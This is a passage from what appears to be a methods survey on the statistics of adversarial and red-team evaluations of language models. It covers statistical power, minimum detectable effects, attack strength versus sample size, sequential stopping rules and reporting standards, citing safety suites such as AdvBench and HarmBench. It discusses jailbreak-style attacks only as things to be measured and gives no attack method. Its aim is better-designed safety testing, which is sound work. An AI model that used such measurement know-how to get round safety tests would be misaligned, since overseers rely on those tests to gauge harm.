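Calculating power after the study from the observed drop only restates the p-value, as Card and colleagues point out. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how prompt wording affects language models that grade answers, comes close to this mistake. It labels a comparison underpowered if the minimum detectable effect is larger than the observed effect, which was true of 36 of the 68 comparisons on three of its four tasks. If that minimum is 2.8 standard errors, the label only means that the p-value was above about 0.005. *JudgeSense* is still right to warn that a small estimate from such a comparison is not evidence of a small effect.

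### What happens when a study is too small

With 500 items and 20% of them discordant, the standard error of the drop is 2 points, so an estimate has to reach 3.9 points to be significant. If the true drop is 2 points, only 17% of studies will get a significant result. Those studies will report a drop of about 5 points on average, 2.5 times the true one, because smaller estimates aren't significant. The other 83% will find no significant drop, and some of them may wrongly describe the model as robust. If journals and conferences favour significant results, readers will mostly see the exaggerated drops.

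Card and colleagues consider a milder case, in which a new model is 2 points better than an old one and the two agree on 90% of items. With 500 items, the power is about 25%, and significant results overstate the gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

They also surveyed results on GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. On MRPC, a task with 1,725 test items, the minimum detectable improvement was about 1.6 points, while papers that claimed a new record had improved on their baselines by an average of 0.6 points. They estimated that only 46% of all the comparisons they collected had adequate power. Most of the papers had reported no significance test, so this figure relies on a regression that predicts how often the models agreed.

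*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a 2026 survey, calculates the statistical power of eight safety test suites to detect a halving of the rate of harmful answers, from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranges from 15% to 59%. It is 23% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 19% for HarmBench, which has 400. Reaching 80% power with a two-sided test would take about 4,670 prompts per model.

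These figures treat the two models' results as independent, although both models would normally answer the same prompts. If every prompt that breaks the safer model also breaks the other, a paired test would need only about 1,600 prompts, which is still three times the size of AdvBench. The figures also assume a harm rate of 1%, but strong attacks often have much higher success rates. At a rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

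Many studies of attacks use even fewer prompts. Beyer and colleagues list examples with 40, 50, 100 and 159. If two attacks each succeed on about half the prompts and their results are unrelated, the smallest difference in success rate that a study can reliably detect is about 30 percentage points with 40 prompts and about 16 with 159. Such studies can show that an attack works, but they can't rank it against others of similar strength.

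A small study is less misleading if it reports the smallest effect it could have detected. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift in language models' stored memories, measured a difference of 0.009 on 172 items and reports that the smallest difference it could have detected was 0.033. It concludes that the result is at least as consistent with a small real effect as with no effect, and that telling them apart would take 10 to 15 times as many items.

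*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning, also reports minimum detectable effects for McNemar's test, with 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs. But only 35 of its 52 detected biases have a confidence interval that excludes zero, probably because the intervals use the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two independent groups and ignores the pairing.

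### More items or a stronger attack

With a fixed budget, every increase in the strength of the attack leaves fewer items to attack. The two sources of error combine as follows:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose the true robust accuracy is 60%, and a compute budget allows either a strong attack on 500 items or a weak one, using a tenth of the compute per item, on 5,000. The weak attack misses some failures and overstates robust accuracy by 4 points. Its standard error is only 0.7 points, but its total (root-mean-square) error is about 4.1, and its interval of ±1.4 points would almost never contain the true value. The strong attack, if it has no bias, has a total error of about 2.2 points. The weak attack would be better only if its bias were below about 2.1 points.

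A weak attack can also distort comparisons. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a model that retrieves documents, before and after training it against attacks. The training seemed to reduce the attack success rate much more when the attack used a small search than when it used a larger one, so testing with only the small search would have overstated the benefit of the defence. The larger search could examine up to 16 times as many texts, because it kept twice as many candidates at each step, tried twice as many variants of each and ran for up to four times as many steps.

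Researchers can combine a weak attack on many items with a strong attack on fewer. In the example, they could use half the budget to run the weak attack on 2,500 random items and the other half to run the strong attack on a random 250 of those. An item counts as robust only if it survives both. They then correct the weak attack's result as they would a prediction from logit margins, by subtracting the share of the 250 that survive the weak attack but fail under the strong one. The standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the strong attack alone. Skipping the strong attack on items the weak one has already broken saves some more computation.

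Recording when each pilot item breaks helps in deciding how strong the attack should be, because one long run then shows what robust accuracy would have been with any shorter run. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose curves of this kind that plot attack success against the number of arithmetic operations used. They prefer operations to queries because the computation required by different attacks can vary by orders of magnitude. If the curve is still rising at the end of the pilot, the budget should go to longer attacks before more items.

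### Stopping early

Attacking items in batches and stopping as soon as the drop is significant raises the false positive rate. Suppose the attack has no effect and the researchers test at the 5% level after every 100 items, up to 500. Each test is another chance for a false positive, and the probability of at least one is about 14%. With no limit on the number of items, they would be certain to get a significant result eventually. Card and colleagues use the established name for this, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

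The 95% confidence interval has the same problem, because its coverage assumes that the number of items was fixed in advance. A researcher who keeps adding items until the result is significant stops when the estimate happens to be far from zero. The reported drop therefore tends to be too large, and the interval misses the true value more than 5% of the time.

Researchers can account for repeated looks at the results with a group-sequential design, which fixes the number of looks beforehand and uses a stricter significance threshold at each. With five looks, Pocock's method keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming method uses an extremely strict threshold at the first look and one close to the ordinary threshold at the last, so the maximum number of items barely has to increase.

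Other methods let the researcher check the results after every item. One version for attack studies works like a series of bets. The researcher starts with 1 unit and bets half of the current total that each discordant item will be a loss. Each lost item multiplies the total by 1.5, and each gained item halves it. If the attack has no effect, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the researcher can stop as soon as it does. In the example with 130 lost and 30 gained items, reaching 20 would typically take about 15 discordant items, or roughly 50 attacks.

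The drawback is lower power to detect small drops. With 20 items lost and 8 gained, McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.023, but the bets would end at about 13 units. The result would be significant only if the total had passed 20 along the way.

A confidence sequence comes from repeating this kind of test for every possible accuracy and keeping the values that the bets have not ruled out. It is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the accuracy being estimated, however many times one checks the results. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build these sequences for benchmark scores and use earlier models' results to choose the next question. In their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat the more elaborate rules. They did not test attacks, but the finding is a reason to start with random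 order.

Researchers who want a precise estimate can instead stop when the interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does this with Bayesian intervals, because a posterior depends only on the data and the prior, not on the reason for stopping. Even so, a researcher who stops when a Bayesian interval excludes zero will report many drops that don't exist if most of the attacks tested do nothing. Stopping on width is much safer, because the width depends mainly on how many items are discordant and much less on the size of the drop. It needs a minimum number of items, since the ordinary interval has zero width until the first discordant item.

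The order of the items must also be random. *Knowing When to Stop* notes that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, can shuffle items but doesn't do so by default. Attacks usually end as soon as they succeed. If researchers attack many items in parallel and stop the job after a fixed time, the finished items will therefore include too many that broke quickly, and robust accuracy will look too low. To avoid this, they should finish every item they started.

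### What to report

Published safety results often leave out basic counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examined nine public documents on frontier models and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. It comes from the documentation of Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, so readers can't work out what share of its answers was harmful.

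A report on an attacked subset should state:

- the benchmark and its version, the number of items in it, how the researchers drew the subset, the identifiers of the items, and any exclusions
- whether the result is meant for the published benchmark or for new items of the same kind
- the number of items in each of the four groups of the paired table
- the attack's limits, software version, steps and restarts, and its computing cost, with the cost of finding the attack separate from the cost of sampling answers, as *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records them
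- the temperature, the number of answers per item, the result of the control run and the grader's error rates in each condition
- the confidence interval for the drop, the method behind it, and the clusters it allows for
- the smallest drop the study was designed to detect, the discordant rate assumed, the stopping rule, and the number of models and attacks compared
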